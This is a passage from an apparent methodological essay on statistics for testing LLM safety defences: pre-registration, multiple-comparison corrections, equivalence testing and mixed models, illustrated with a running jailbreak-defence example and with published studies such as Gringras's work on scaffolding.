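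### Why the list comes first

A false positive rate, like a confidence level, describes how a procedure performs over repeated studies. It therefore depends on what the team would have done if the data had come out differently, and no one can tell this from the data the team collected.

Suppose a team tries a useless defence on one model with three attacks and two judges. It looks at all six results, picks the combination with the largest reduction, and runs a significance test only on that one. A test planned in advance would show a significant reduction 2.5% of the time. The team's test will show one about 14% of the time if the six results are independent, even though the team ran only one test. A reader who knew about all six results could correct for them, but no reader can correct for a third judge that the team would have tried if the first two hadn't shown a significant reduction.

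Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of reform in statistics, say more generally that a p-value or interval keeps its guarantee only if the team collected, selected and analysed the data in the way the method assumes. They cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept on the basis of the study's plan. Results for the first hypothesis were positive in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain some of the 52-point gap, but probably not all of it.

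### What a registration has to fix

A registration for a defence test has to settle every choice that could change the result. For the running example, it might contain the following.

- The estimand is the difference in attack success rate with and without the defence, at one answer per prompt, on requests like the ones collected, for each of models A to D at a named version.
- The primary outcome is the verdict of one named judge at a fixed threshold. Any other judge's results are secondary.
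- The clusters are the 100 requests.
- The family is four tests, one per model, with Holm's correction at 0.05.
- The smallest effect that matters is 5 points.
- If a model returns an error, the team resends the prompt twice and then drops it from both runs. It makes no other exclusions.
- The team stops at 4,000 answers and analyses them once. (Looking at results as they accumulate calls for different methods.)

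Writing down the hypotheses and correction in advance also shows when a study is too small. With a single test, a team needs 316 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on a model like B. If the threshold drops to 0.0125 to allow for four tests, the team needs about 450. With 100 requests, the chance of detecting that effect on B at that threshold is about 18%, and the team can know this before spending anything on the test.

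### Four corrections for many tests

Corrections differ in which error rate they limit. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A developer deciding whether to rely on a defence will usually want to limit the family-wise error rate. Someone screening 200 attacks for promising ones can tolerate a few false positives and will prefer to limit the false discovery rate.

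Take a family of m tests and an error limit α, usually 0.05.

Under *Bonferroni's correction*, a test is significant if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests. If the defence has no effect, each test has a chance of at most α/m of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive, the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of these chances, so it is at most m × α/m = α. This holds however strongly the tests depend on each other, including when they share prompts.

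*Holm's correction* limits the same error but is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest is compared with α.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. It and all larger ones are not significant.

The looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive to at most α. Suppose the defence has no effect in m₀ of the tests. Every rejection before the first false positive is correct, so there are at most m − m₀ of them, and the threshold at that point is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ tests to have a p-value below α/m₀, and the chance of that is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. Again, this holds however the tests depend on each other. Holm's correction rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects and sometimes more, so there is little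 reason to use Bonferroni's for tests.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from m tests, compares the i-th smallest with i × α/m, and finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold. That test and all those with smaller p-values count as significant, even if some missed their own thresholds. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a technical sense, which roughly means that luck that makes one effect look large tends to make the others look large too. Tests of one defence on several models with the same requests often meet this condition, although the proof doesn't carry over automatically to two-sided tests. Comparisons between models can be negatively dependent, because a lucky draw for model B shrinks "A minus B" and inflates "B minus C".

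The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure drops the condition on dependence. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.08 for four tests. For four tests at α = 0.05, the thresholds are:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0060 |
| Second | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 | 0.0120 |
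| Third | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 | 0.0180 |
| Largest | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0240 |

Here is Holm's correction on the running example.

| Model | Holm threshold | p-value, prompts treated as independent | p-value, clustered by request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0125 | below 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| B | 0.0167 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.0250 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.0500 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

With the unclustered p-values, A and B pass and the procedure stops at C. With the clustered ones, it stops at B and only A passes. The other three corrections give the same verdicts, so in this example the verdict on B depends on whether the team clusters, not on which correction it picks. Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix p-values that are too small because the team ignored clustering.

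### How the choice of family changes the verdict

B's unclustered p-value of 0.006 is the second smallest. It passes Holm's correction if there are eight tests (threshold 0.0071) but fails if there are ten (threshold 0.0056), so a team that wants B to pass can find a reason to leave a test out.

Now suppose the team counts all sixteen tests, and each revision happens to reproduce the same four p-values. Holm's correction accepts A's four results and rejects B's, because the fifth smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts B, since the eighth smallest p-value only has to be below 0.025, and so does Benjamini-Yekutieli, with a threshold of 0.0074. (With clustered p-values, A alone passes under any of them.)

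The right number of tests to correct for depends on how the team will use the revisions. It is sixteen if the team could claim success from any of the four rounds. If a revision fixes a bug and the team will report the corrected result whatever it is, the old tests drop out and the family of tests stays at four. The correction also depends on the intended claim. The team has to correct for four tests to say that the defence works on *at least one* model, but needs no correction to say that it works on *every* model, because all four tests have to pass.

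Large evaluations often divide their tests into several families. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied whether three AI judges change their verdicts when the same texts are relabelled or reordered. They applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction separately to a primary family of 369 tests and a secondary family of 1,656. Merging the two would have made the threshold for the smallest primary p-value about seven times stricter. Such a split is reasonable when a team decides in advance which outcomes are primary, but a team that chooses after seeing the results could put the ones it favours in the smaller family, where the correction is less strict.

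Many safety papers do not adjust for multiple comparisons. *Breaking the Assumptions* has a table with 30 combinations of defence test conditions and does not correct for them. It discloses this and notes that the table's highlighting is descriptive. Disclosure is better than saying nothing, but 30 independent tests of useless defences would produce at least one significant result at the 5% level 79% of the time, and readers tend to remember the highlighted cells.

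### Intervals for several effects at once

The same problem affects confidence intervals. If a team reports 95% intervals for four models, each interval has a 5% chance of missing its true value, and the chance that at least one misses is larger. *Simultaneous intervals* keep the chance that any of them misses at 5%. The simplest method sets each of the four intervals at 98.75% confidence, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50.

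| Model | Effect (points) | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −28.0 to −12.0 | −30.2 to −9.8 |
| B | −5 | −11.2 to +1.2 | −12.9 to +2.9 |
| C | −2 | −7.7 to +3.7 | −9.2 to +5.2 |
| D | −1 | −6.5 to +4.5 | −8.0 to +6.0 |

These intervals match Bonferroni's correction. Holm's correction has no equally simple matching intervals, so a result can be significant under Holm's correction while its simultaneous interval includes zero. Teams that correct their tests often leave the intervals uncorrected, as Agrawal and Mamidi do, though they label the intervals as uncorrected. One would expect about 18 of 369 such intervals to miss their true values.

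A team that highlights only model A because A had the best result should at least use the simultaneous interval. Unlike the separate interval, it covers A's true effect regardless of how the team chose A.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

As model C's interval showed, a non-significant result does not rule out an effect. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences against encoded jailbreaks of models that read images, repeated its measurements on new requests to check that the design had not been tuned to its original test requests. Two of 32 comparisons between old and new requests had p-values below 0.05, but neither passed Bonferroni's correction, and the study reports no significant difference. This is a fair reading, since chance alone would produce 1.6 such results on average. But a correction protects against overclaiming only when the claim is that a difference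 exists. Here the favourable result was finding no difference, which a stricter correction makes more likely.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the team to show that any effect, in either direction, is smaller than a chosen margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the effect lies above the lower margin and the other for whether it lies below the upper margin. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between the two margins.

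Suppose the team wants to claim that the defence makes no practical difference on model D, using the registered margin of 5 points. It cannot, because D's clustered 90% interval runs from −5.6 to +3.6 points, which extends below −5. (The unclustered interval, −3.6 to +1.6, would have fallen within the margin.) If the team had set the margin after seeing the data, it could have chosen 6 points and declared equivalence, so the margin has to be in the registration.

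### A registered study of 62,808 answers

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used most of these tools to test whether scaffolds change a model's safety scores. A scaffold is software that makes a model reason in steps or splits its work into parts. Developers usually deploy models in scaffolds, but safety tests usually query the model directly. The study has the same paired design as a test of a jailbreak defence, with every question put to a model under every condition.

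He used 2,617 questions from tests of four properties: sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), social bias, truthfulness and excessive refusal. Six models answered each question in four configurations, which makes 62,808 answers. One configuration was the model alone. A second, ReAct, had the model reason in a loop. In the multi-agent configuration a critic reviewed the model's answer, and map-reduce split the question into sub-questions and merged the results. Gringras registered the hypotheses, the statistical model and an equivalence margin of 2 points on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before collecting data. His main family had three tests, comparing each scaffold with the model alone. The March 2026 version reports:

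| Scaffold | Change in safe answers (points) | 95% interval | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.7 | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Multi-agent | −0.6 | −1.3 to 0.0 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Holm's correction can also be applied by multiplying the p-values instead of lowering the thresholds: the smallest by three, the second by two and the last by one. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 72.8% to 65.5%, or one additional unsafe answer in every 14. ReAct's effect was statistically significant and also equivalent to zero within 2 points. Both can be true because, with this many answers, an effect too small to matter can still be significant.

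Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Within that margin, the average effects of ReAct and multi-agent were equivalent to zero, but most of their effects on individual tests were not. Only four of the twelve comparisons, one for each scaffold on each test, were equivalent to zero. Multi-agent lost 7.6 points on social bias and gained 4.1 on truthfulness, which largely cancelled out in the average. The averages also hide differences between models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost about 15 points, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Equivalence on average therefore offers little reassurance to anyone deploying one model for one purpose. Gringras himself calls the aggregate result misleading in his post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

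The same post says that three of five directional predictions failed. Gringras had expected multi-agent scaffolds to increase excessive refusal, but it fell from 16.1% to 13.9%, which was not a significant change. Gringras had also expected truthfulness scores to stay the same, but map-reduce cut them by 19.5 points. The third failed prediction was that safety would fall smoothly as scaffolds grew more complex. Safety stayed level until it dropped at map-reduce.

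The paper counts failed predictions differently from the post. Its results section reports a failed prediction about social bias that the post leaves out, and treats the complexity prediction as partly supported because the registered trend test was significant. Its methods section lists sycophancy among the failures, but the results section reports that prediction as confirmed. A strict reader could count four of the five predictions as failures. Registration made it hard to hide that most predictions failed, but the paper also needed to define failure in advance.

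A later revision analyses 60,112 answers instead of 62,808. It has no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro, which accounts for 2,000 of the missing answers. The map-reduce loss is still 7.3 points. The multi-agent effect is now −0.8 points with an interval of −1.5 to −0.2, which excludes zero but stays within the margin. ReAct's adjusted p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.017.

The revision also corrects the standard errors in a side analysis that repeated the scaffold comparisons under 18 sets of analytic choices. Clustering by question turned 13 of 54 results from non-significant to significant and none the other way. This happened because Gringras's earlier standard errors had ignored the pairing, which clustering by question accounts for. In the running example, where clustering weakened the evidence, the analysis had already accounted for the pairing.

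### A registered correction missing from the code

Registering a correction does not guarantee that anyone will apply it. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) set out to reproduce a claim about models that reason in written steps. At each step, one can sample a few quick answers and measure how much they disagree (their entropy). The claim was that a final answer is more likely to be right if the disagreement shrinks at every step, and that the total shrinkage does little to predict whether the answer is right.

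Cochran registered five hypotheses on 29 August 2026, before any confirmatory run, with Holm's correction for three of them. The analysis code, which he had also frozen in advance, did not contain the correction. He applied it afterwards and declared the omission as a deviation. On the main model, the family had four p-values:

| Test | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| More backward steps, fewer right answers (MATH-500) | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0125 |
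| More backward steps, fewer right answers (GSM8K) | 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0167 |
| Steady shrinkage, more right answers (GSM8K) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0250 |
| Steady shrinkage, more right answers (MATH-500) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0500 |

GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of math problems, and a backward step is one where the disagreement grew. All four tests pass by a factor of thousands, so the omission changed nothing. An earlier revision of the paper used a family of sixteen tests that covered models the registration treated as secondary and left out one primary hypothesis. Because the registration was public, Cochran could identify that family as the wrong one and demote it to an exploratory check.

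The omitted hypothesis concerned a filter meant to leave fewer wrong answers among those accepted than a simpler rule that accepts the same number. The code had let the filter accept more answers than the simple rule, and every interval in that comparison included zero. Cochran rescored the stored data at equal numbers, as registered, and the filter improved on the simple rule by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 15.5 on MATH-500, with both intervals above zero. Rescoring required a rule for breaking ties, which he chose after seeing the first result. The rule ignores whether answers are right and averages over 100 random draws, so it's hard to see how it could favour the filter. Even so, the hypothesis went from unsupported to supported because of a decision made after the results were in, so readers should trust it less than the four tests in the table.

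### Where plans fall short

Some critics of registration point out that plans are often too vague to bind anyone. Both studies support this. Cochran had not specified whether a hypothesis tested on two datasets counts as one test or two, and Gringras had not specified whether runs with long inputs belonged in the main dataset. Cochran chose the stricter count afterwards, and the choice made no difference. More detail would help, but even frozen code is not enough, as Cochran's missing correction shows. An easy safeguard would be to run the code on invented data before registering and check that it produces every number specified in the plan.

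Sometimes a plan also cannot be followed, because a provider retires a model or a planned comparison turns out to be impossible. Alotaibi and Ahmed fixed their hypotheses and primary pairs of safeguards before the first run, but one safeguard in a designated pair let no attacks through, so they could not compute a correlation for that pair. They added another pair and declared the change. Cochran planned to estimate an effect on a model trained for long reasoning, but only 3 of its 500 MATH-500 answers showed the steady shrinkage he needed, so he reported that the effect could not be estimated. Gringras replaced his planned statistical model because the software could not fit it. In March he wrote that the estimates were the same across the versions he had tried, but in the later revision he concedes that he never fitted a matching version and cannot compare them.

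Declaring a deviation lets readers judge it but doesn't make it harmless. Declaring it helps most when the study reports the result with and without the change, as Gringras did after adding a sixth model to the planned five. The registration can also set a rule in advance for models that become unavailable. For example, if the provider withdraws model C halfway through, the team keeps the family at four tests and counts C as not significant, so that losing a test doesn't loosen the thresholds for the others.

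The most serious objection is that exploration finds the failures that matter. Gringras's main discovery was not among his hypotheses. He traced the map-reduce loss and found that the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. Keeping the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. He then gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the form alone moved safety scores by 6 to 20 points, more than most scaffolds did. A team that ran only its registered tests would have reported that map-reduce makes models less safe and missed the more likely explanation.

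Registration still allows all of this, but it requires the team to label such findings exploratory and to register a new phase before treating them as confirmed. The plan for *Blind, Not Weak* did not include attackers that adapt to the defence, and the study labels their results exploratory. Gringras registered his follow-up on question format separately, with 18 tests that could have refuted the finding. Fifteen passed and three passed in part, although the later revision reports that errors in scoring the open-ended answers remain unresolved.

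The value of a second phase depends on how separate it is from the first. Gringras also registered a follow-up on the wording of scaffold prompts, and described its sample in the March version as fresh and non-overlapping. But in the revision, Gringras notes that all 600 items are in the primary dataset and that earlier probes had suggested the hypotheses.

Registration matters less when the claim is only that a defence *can* fail. If a red team finds a prompt that gets past a defence nine times in ten, it can share the prompt for others to test, and how many prompts the team tried first doesn't matter. A claim that the defence lowers attack success by 20 points can't be checked by testing one prompt, because the number depends on everything the team chose to count.

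## The case for one statistical model of all the variation

The team tested one defence with one set of requests on models A to D, so the result on each model is evidence about the others. Holm's correction treats the four tests as unrelated questions and makes each one harder to pass. On a rival view, the team should estimate the variation from requests, wordings, models and repeated runs together in a single statistical model, which would remove most of the need for corrections. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of talk slides, argues that generalized linear models "have existed for 51 years" and solve nearly every version of the problem. It calls Miller's error bars correct but "very myopic". Miller corrects the variance for clusters but, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, does not model the levels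 of variation that produce the clusters.

### The terms of a mixed model

For a defence test, the basic equation is:

logit P(attack succeeds) = α + β·d + u_r + v_m + δ_m·d

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and d is 1 with the defence and 0 without it.

- α is the log-odds of success without the defence, for an average request on an average model.
- β is the average change in log-odds when the team adds the defence.
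- u_r is the request intercept. It is high for requests that models answer easily.
- v_m is the model intercept. It is high for models that are easy to attack.
- δ_m is the defence-by-model term, the amount by which the defence's effect on model m differs from the average. The effect on model A is β + δ_A.

The equation is "mixed" because it contains both *fixed effects* and *random effects*. The analyst estimates the fixed effects, α and β, directly. The other three terms are random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, estimating the spread of each distribution from the data.

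The model for the running example needs two more terms. One is an intercept for each wording, since the team ran every wording both with and without the defence. The other lets the defence's effect vary by request. Without this second term, the equation gives the defence the same effect on the log-odds of every request, and if that is wrong, the standard error of β will be too small. The example also has only one run per wording and condition. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests altered versions of benchmark questions, has the same limitation and notes that it cannot separate run-to-run noise from the effect of the wording.

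The coefficients are in log-odds and need converting to percentage points. Model A's fall from 40% to 20% is a change of −0.98 in log-odds. The same change would lower a request's success rate from 50% to 27%, or from 5% to 2%. To convert the effect, the analyst predicts the success rate of every request with and without the defence and averages the differences.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a mixed logistic model to jailbreak attempts on systems that accept both images and text. Its prompt intercepts have a variance of 3.67 and its participant intercepts 0.43. A logistic model adds a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, to each outcome, so two attempts that share only a prompt have a correlation of about 0.5 on the logit scale. The study also lets the effect of text-only prompts differ by model. Its coefficients imply that dropping the image multiplied the odds of success by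 about 11 on GPT-4o and cut them by about 63% on Qwen VL Plus, a reversal that a single average effect would have hidden.

The statistical model can also include an intercept for each judge. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) includes one for each of its 18 human raters and each of its 363 prompts, so that a strict rater does not make the answers they rated look safer.

### Partial pooling in the running example

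Random effects change the estimates themselves. An analyst could average the four models and ignore their differences (complete pooling) or estimate each one alone (no pooling). A mixed model does something in between, called *partial pooling* or *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on its uncertainty. The calculation is easy to follow in percentage points, with the clustered standard errors:

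1. The average of the four effects is −7 points.
2. The variance of the four estimates around it is (13² + 2² + 5² + 6²)/3 = 78.
3. Sampling error alone would produce some of this spread. The average squared standard error is (16.8 + 10.1 + 8.4 + 7.8)/4, or about 10.8.
4. The difference, 78 − 10.8, leaves a between-model variance of about 67 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 8.2 points.
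5. Each model keeps a share of its distance from the average, equal to the between-model variance divided by the sum of that variance and its own squared standard error. For model A the share is 67/(67 + 16.8) = 0.80, so its effect becomes −7 + 0.80 × (−13) = −17.4 points.

| Model | Separate estimate (points) | Share of distance kept | Partially pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 0.80 | −17.4 |
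| B | −5 | 0.87 | −5.3 |
| C | −2 | 0.89 | −2.6 |
| D | −1 | 0.90 | −1.6 |

Model A moves most because it is furthest from the average and has the largest standard error. This is reasonable, since the most impressive of several noisy results probably owes something to luck. (The calculation treats the four estimates as independent. If the shared requests give them a correlation of 0.5, the between-model variance comes out at about 72.)

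### Shrinkage in place of a correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, make the best-known argument that shrinkage can replace corrections. They worry about getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size, and not much about false positives as usually defined, because they doubt that an effect is ever exactly zero. Bonferroni's correction widens the intervals but doesn't change exaggerated estimates, whereas partial pooling shrinks them toward a common mean.

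Partial pooling also makes fewer comparisons significant. For two groups with the same standard error σ and a between-group variance τ², it multiplies the test statistic for their difference by 1/√(1 + σ²/τ²). If the groups hardly differ, this factor is near zero and almost no difference is significant. If they differ a lot, the factor is near 1 and real differences remain significant. Bonferroni's correction is equally strict in both cases.

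Gelman and colleagues ran a simulation using the standard errors from a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They drew the schools' true effects from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, smaller than any of the standard errors, and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 rounds. Estimating each school separately produced at least one significant difference in 47% of rounds, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. Partial pooling produced at least one significant difference in 5% of rounds, and 89% of them had the right sign.

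That result is about differences *between* groups. A team testing a defence mostly wants to know whether the effect on each model differs from zero, and shrinkage pulls estimates towards the group average, which may be far from zero. In another of their examples, an infant health programme at eight sites, four of the eight Bonferroni intervals for one group of children included zero, while none of the partially pooled intervals came close. Pooling helps if the sites really are alike, but otherwise it can make a site where the programme does nothing look like a success.

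The premise that no effect is exactly zero also does not always hold for safeguards, since a filter that never reacts to a certain kind of attack has no effect on it. Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" when true effects are close to zero, as in a study that claimed attractive parents have more daughters. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) cites their argument but still calls the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons unclear.

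Only terms that share a distribution shrink in this way. *Same Model, Different Weakness* gives its fixed effects a separate prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale. This prior would shrink an effect with a standard error of 0.2 by 1%, so it offers almost no protection to someone scanning a long table of such effects.

### What mixed models gain with 22 models

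The largest demonstration in AI testing is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. The paper tests 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

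The mixed models improved the estimates of generalized accuracy, giving about the same values as simple averages but with narrower intervals. NIST attributes the extra precision to additional assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check, and says that it depends on a well-specified model. For benchmark accuracy, the fixed-list measure, the usual standard error was too large, and this could be corrected without regression.

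The mixed models also show where scores vary. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their scores varied more from question to question. A team with a limited budget could use such results to decide whether to add requests or run each one more times. However, none of the three benchmarks tests a safeguard, and 22 models provide much more information about variation between models than four do.

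*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports a similar breakdown for reasoning tests, in which repeated runs account for only about 1% of the variance. That 1% covers only differences in how well whole runs score. Changes in individual answers from run to run would fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the total, so the 1% figure does not show that one run is enough.

### The claim for fewer than 20 data points

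*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Bayesian methods combine a prior with the data to give a distribution of plausible values for each effect. Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and that comparisons need no correction because one model estimates every effect at once.

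The paper cites textbooks for its claim about small samples but doesn't test it with a simulation. Its own examples have much larger samples. The example it describes as short of data has ten attempts per task and model, but 11,650 observations in total. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions.

The prior in that second example puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations between domains below about 0.2 on the logit scale, yet the two domain scores differ by 1.8. The data overrode the prior because there were thousands of answers, but they might not with only 20 per domain. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the estimate for a domain with 20 answers and a raw score near 50% would keep only about 5% of that score's distance from the average. The estimate would look stable because most of it came from the prior.

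Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for equivalence that a safety team should avoid. They call two models equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A tiny test of one model produces a wide interval that can contain the other's, so collecting less data makes equivalence easier to declare. A margin fixed in advance avoids this problem, because a wider interval is less likely to fit within it.

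One of their findings probably does apply to jailbreak tests. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted better than an ordinary binomial model. Jailbreak tests would show the same pattern if the model always refused some requests and always answered others.

### Clusters found from the text of the prompts

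Fitting a mixed model requires knowing which prompts belong together. The groups are obvious for five wordings of one request, but less so for a public set that contains near-duplicates. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find the groups automatically. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group prompts that lie near each other. The number of groups is unknown, so the method tries many values and gives more weight to those that explain the results better.

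They applied it to four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They ran each set 25 times on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Their method predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than methods that ignore the groups. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The groups also matched well with those that people had marked by hand.

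The largest improvement came from prompts that ask for terminal control codes, which can disrupt software that processes the answer:

| Analysis of the control-code prompts | Mamba success rate | Pythia success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| Grouped by embedding | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |

The gap between the two models shrinks from 10 points to 2, partly because the estimand has changed. The method weights every group equally, so a lone prompt counts as much as a group of twenty near-copies. This may be the better average, but a team should choose the weighting before seeing which model benefits.

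The intervals are also narrower, although finding fewer independent prompts would normally widen them. This is because the method assumes that every prompt in a group has the same success rate, and because its intervals cover only the groups already in the test. They are closer to a measure of benchmark accuracy than of performance on new kinds of attack. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing rates to differ within groups in future work. Their method also estimates each group's rate separately, so it pools data completely within groups but not between them.

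### Four models and an outlier

Partial pooling depends on the between-model variance, which can be estimated only very imprecisely from four models. If the true effects are normally distributed, an approximate 95% interval for that variance in the running example runs from 14 to about 1,070 squared points. Model A's pooled estimate would be about −13 points with the variance at the lower end of that interval and about −20 with it at the upper end.

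Almost all of the estimated variance comes from model A. Without it, B, C and D differ by less than would be expected from their standard errors, so the moment estimate of the variance is zero and all three get the same estimated effect, about −2.7 points.

The prior therefore matters a lot. The next table repeats the calculation for four assumed standard deviations between models. It also allows for uncertainty in the average and weights precise estimates more heavily, which is why A's estimate at 8.2 is −17.3 rather than −17.4.

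| Assumed standard deviation between models (points) | Model A (95% interval) | Model B (95% interval) | Model D (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8.3 (−12.9 to −3.7) | −5.4 (−9.6 to −1.1) | −4.0 (−8.0 to 0.0) |
| 4 | −12.9 (−19.1 to −6.7) | −5.4 (−10.7 to −0.2) | −2.7 (−7.5 to +2.1) |
| 8.2 | −17.3 (−24.7 to −9.9) | −5.2 (−11.1 to +0.7) | −1.6 (−6.8 to +3.7) |
| 20 | −19.5 (−27.4 to −11.6) | −5.0 (−11.2 to +1.1) | −1.1 (−6.5 to +4.3) |

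The defence has a clear effect on A in every row. On B, the interval excludes zero only if the analyst assumes that the models are fairly similar, and in that case the evidence for an effect on B comes from the results for A.

This borrowing can raise the false positive rate, so shrinkage alone does not hold that rate at any stated level. Suppose the defence lowers success by 20 points on A and has no effect on the other three. Tested alone, D would show a significant reduction 2.5% of the time. With the same standard errors, partial pooling raises that to about 3% if the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 8.2 points, 6% at 4 points and 15% at 2 points.

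Cancer researchers face the same problem in *basket trials*, which give one drug to patients with several kinds of cancer. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, warn that the variance between cancer types is hard to estimate when there are few types, and that underestimating it increases false positives. The inverse-gamma prior, a common choice that many analysts had thought neutral, can cause this underestimate. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, explain that one cancer type with a strong response raises the estimates for types on which the drug has no effect.

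Partial pooling assumes that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests a larger effect in one than in another. If A were the only model without safety training, the team would have had reason to expect the defence to help it more, and the assumption would fail. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) avoids this assumption for models by treating the choice of model as fixed, and treats test items, wordings and repeated runs as random. Wordings are exchangeable only if they keep the task, the content and the answer format the same.

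### How defenders of pooling reply

Defenders of pooling can answer that these faults come from using too simple a statistical model. If safety training is known to matter, the statistical model should include it as a predictor, so that estimates shrink towards the value expected for AI models of that kind. But four AI models give little information for estimating another coefficient. Using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal also lets an outlier like A stay further from the rest.

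Another option, used in basket trials, is the *exchangeability-nonexchangeability* model, which gives each group some probability, usually 50%, of being separate from the others. Daniells and colleagues expected a 50% probability to borrow too much from outliers, so they base the probability on how similar the results are and exclude any group that differs from all the others by more than a cut-off. In their simulations, this version could keep false positives at the intended rate even with an outlier present. They recommend choosing the cut-off by simulation before the trial. In the running example, a cut-off of 10 points would exclude A, because the closest group is 15 points away.

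Simulation can also provide the missing error rate. The team simulates data in which the defence does nothing, runs the full analysis many times, and raises the threshold for success until false positives are as rare as it wants. It should repeat this with a defence that works on only one model, because a threshold that keeps false positives rare when every effect is zero may not do so when one effect is real.

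The standard response to concerns about the choice of prior is a sensitivity check, in which the analyst refits the model under several priors and reports how the results change. Zhou and Ji describe half-t priors on the standard deviation as a less informative starting point. Llewellyn and colleagues ran a sensitivity check and found that their results changed only under strongly informative priors. In the running example, the claim about A would pass this check and the claim about B would fail. Luettgau and colleagues add *prior predictive checks*, which generate data from the prior alone to see whether it implies absurd results. Their workflow also has the analyst fit several models and select the best, so for its error rates to be meaningful, a team should register the candidate models, the priors and the rule for selecting a model.

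With only four models, the sensible compromise is to treat requests and wordings as random and to estimate the defence's effect on each model separately. A hundred requests are enough to estimate how much the effect varies between requests. The four effects still need Holm's correction, but the team no longer has to guess how alike the models are. Partial pooling across models becomes more attractive with a collection as large as NIST's, provided that a few models do not dominate the estimated variance.

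## The case for evidence that stays valid under repeated updating

Pre-registration in its usual form and the mixed models from the last section both assume that a team analyses its data once. But teams that keep testing a safeguard usually collect some answers, look at the effect, and then decide whether to collect more.

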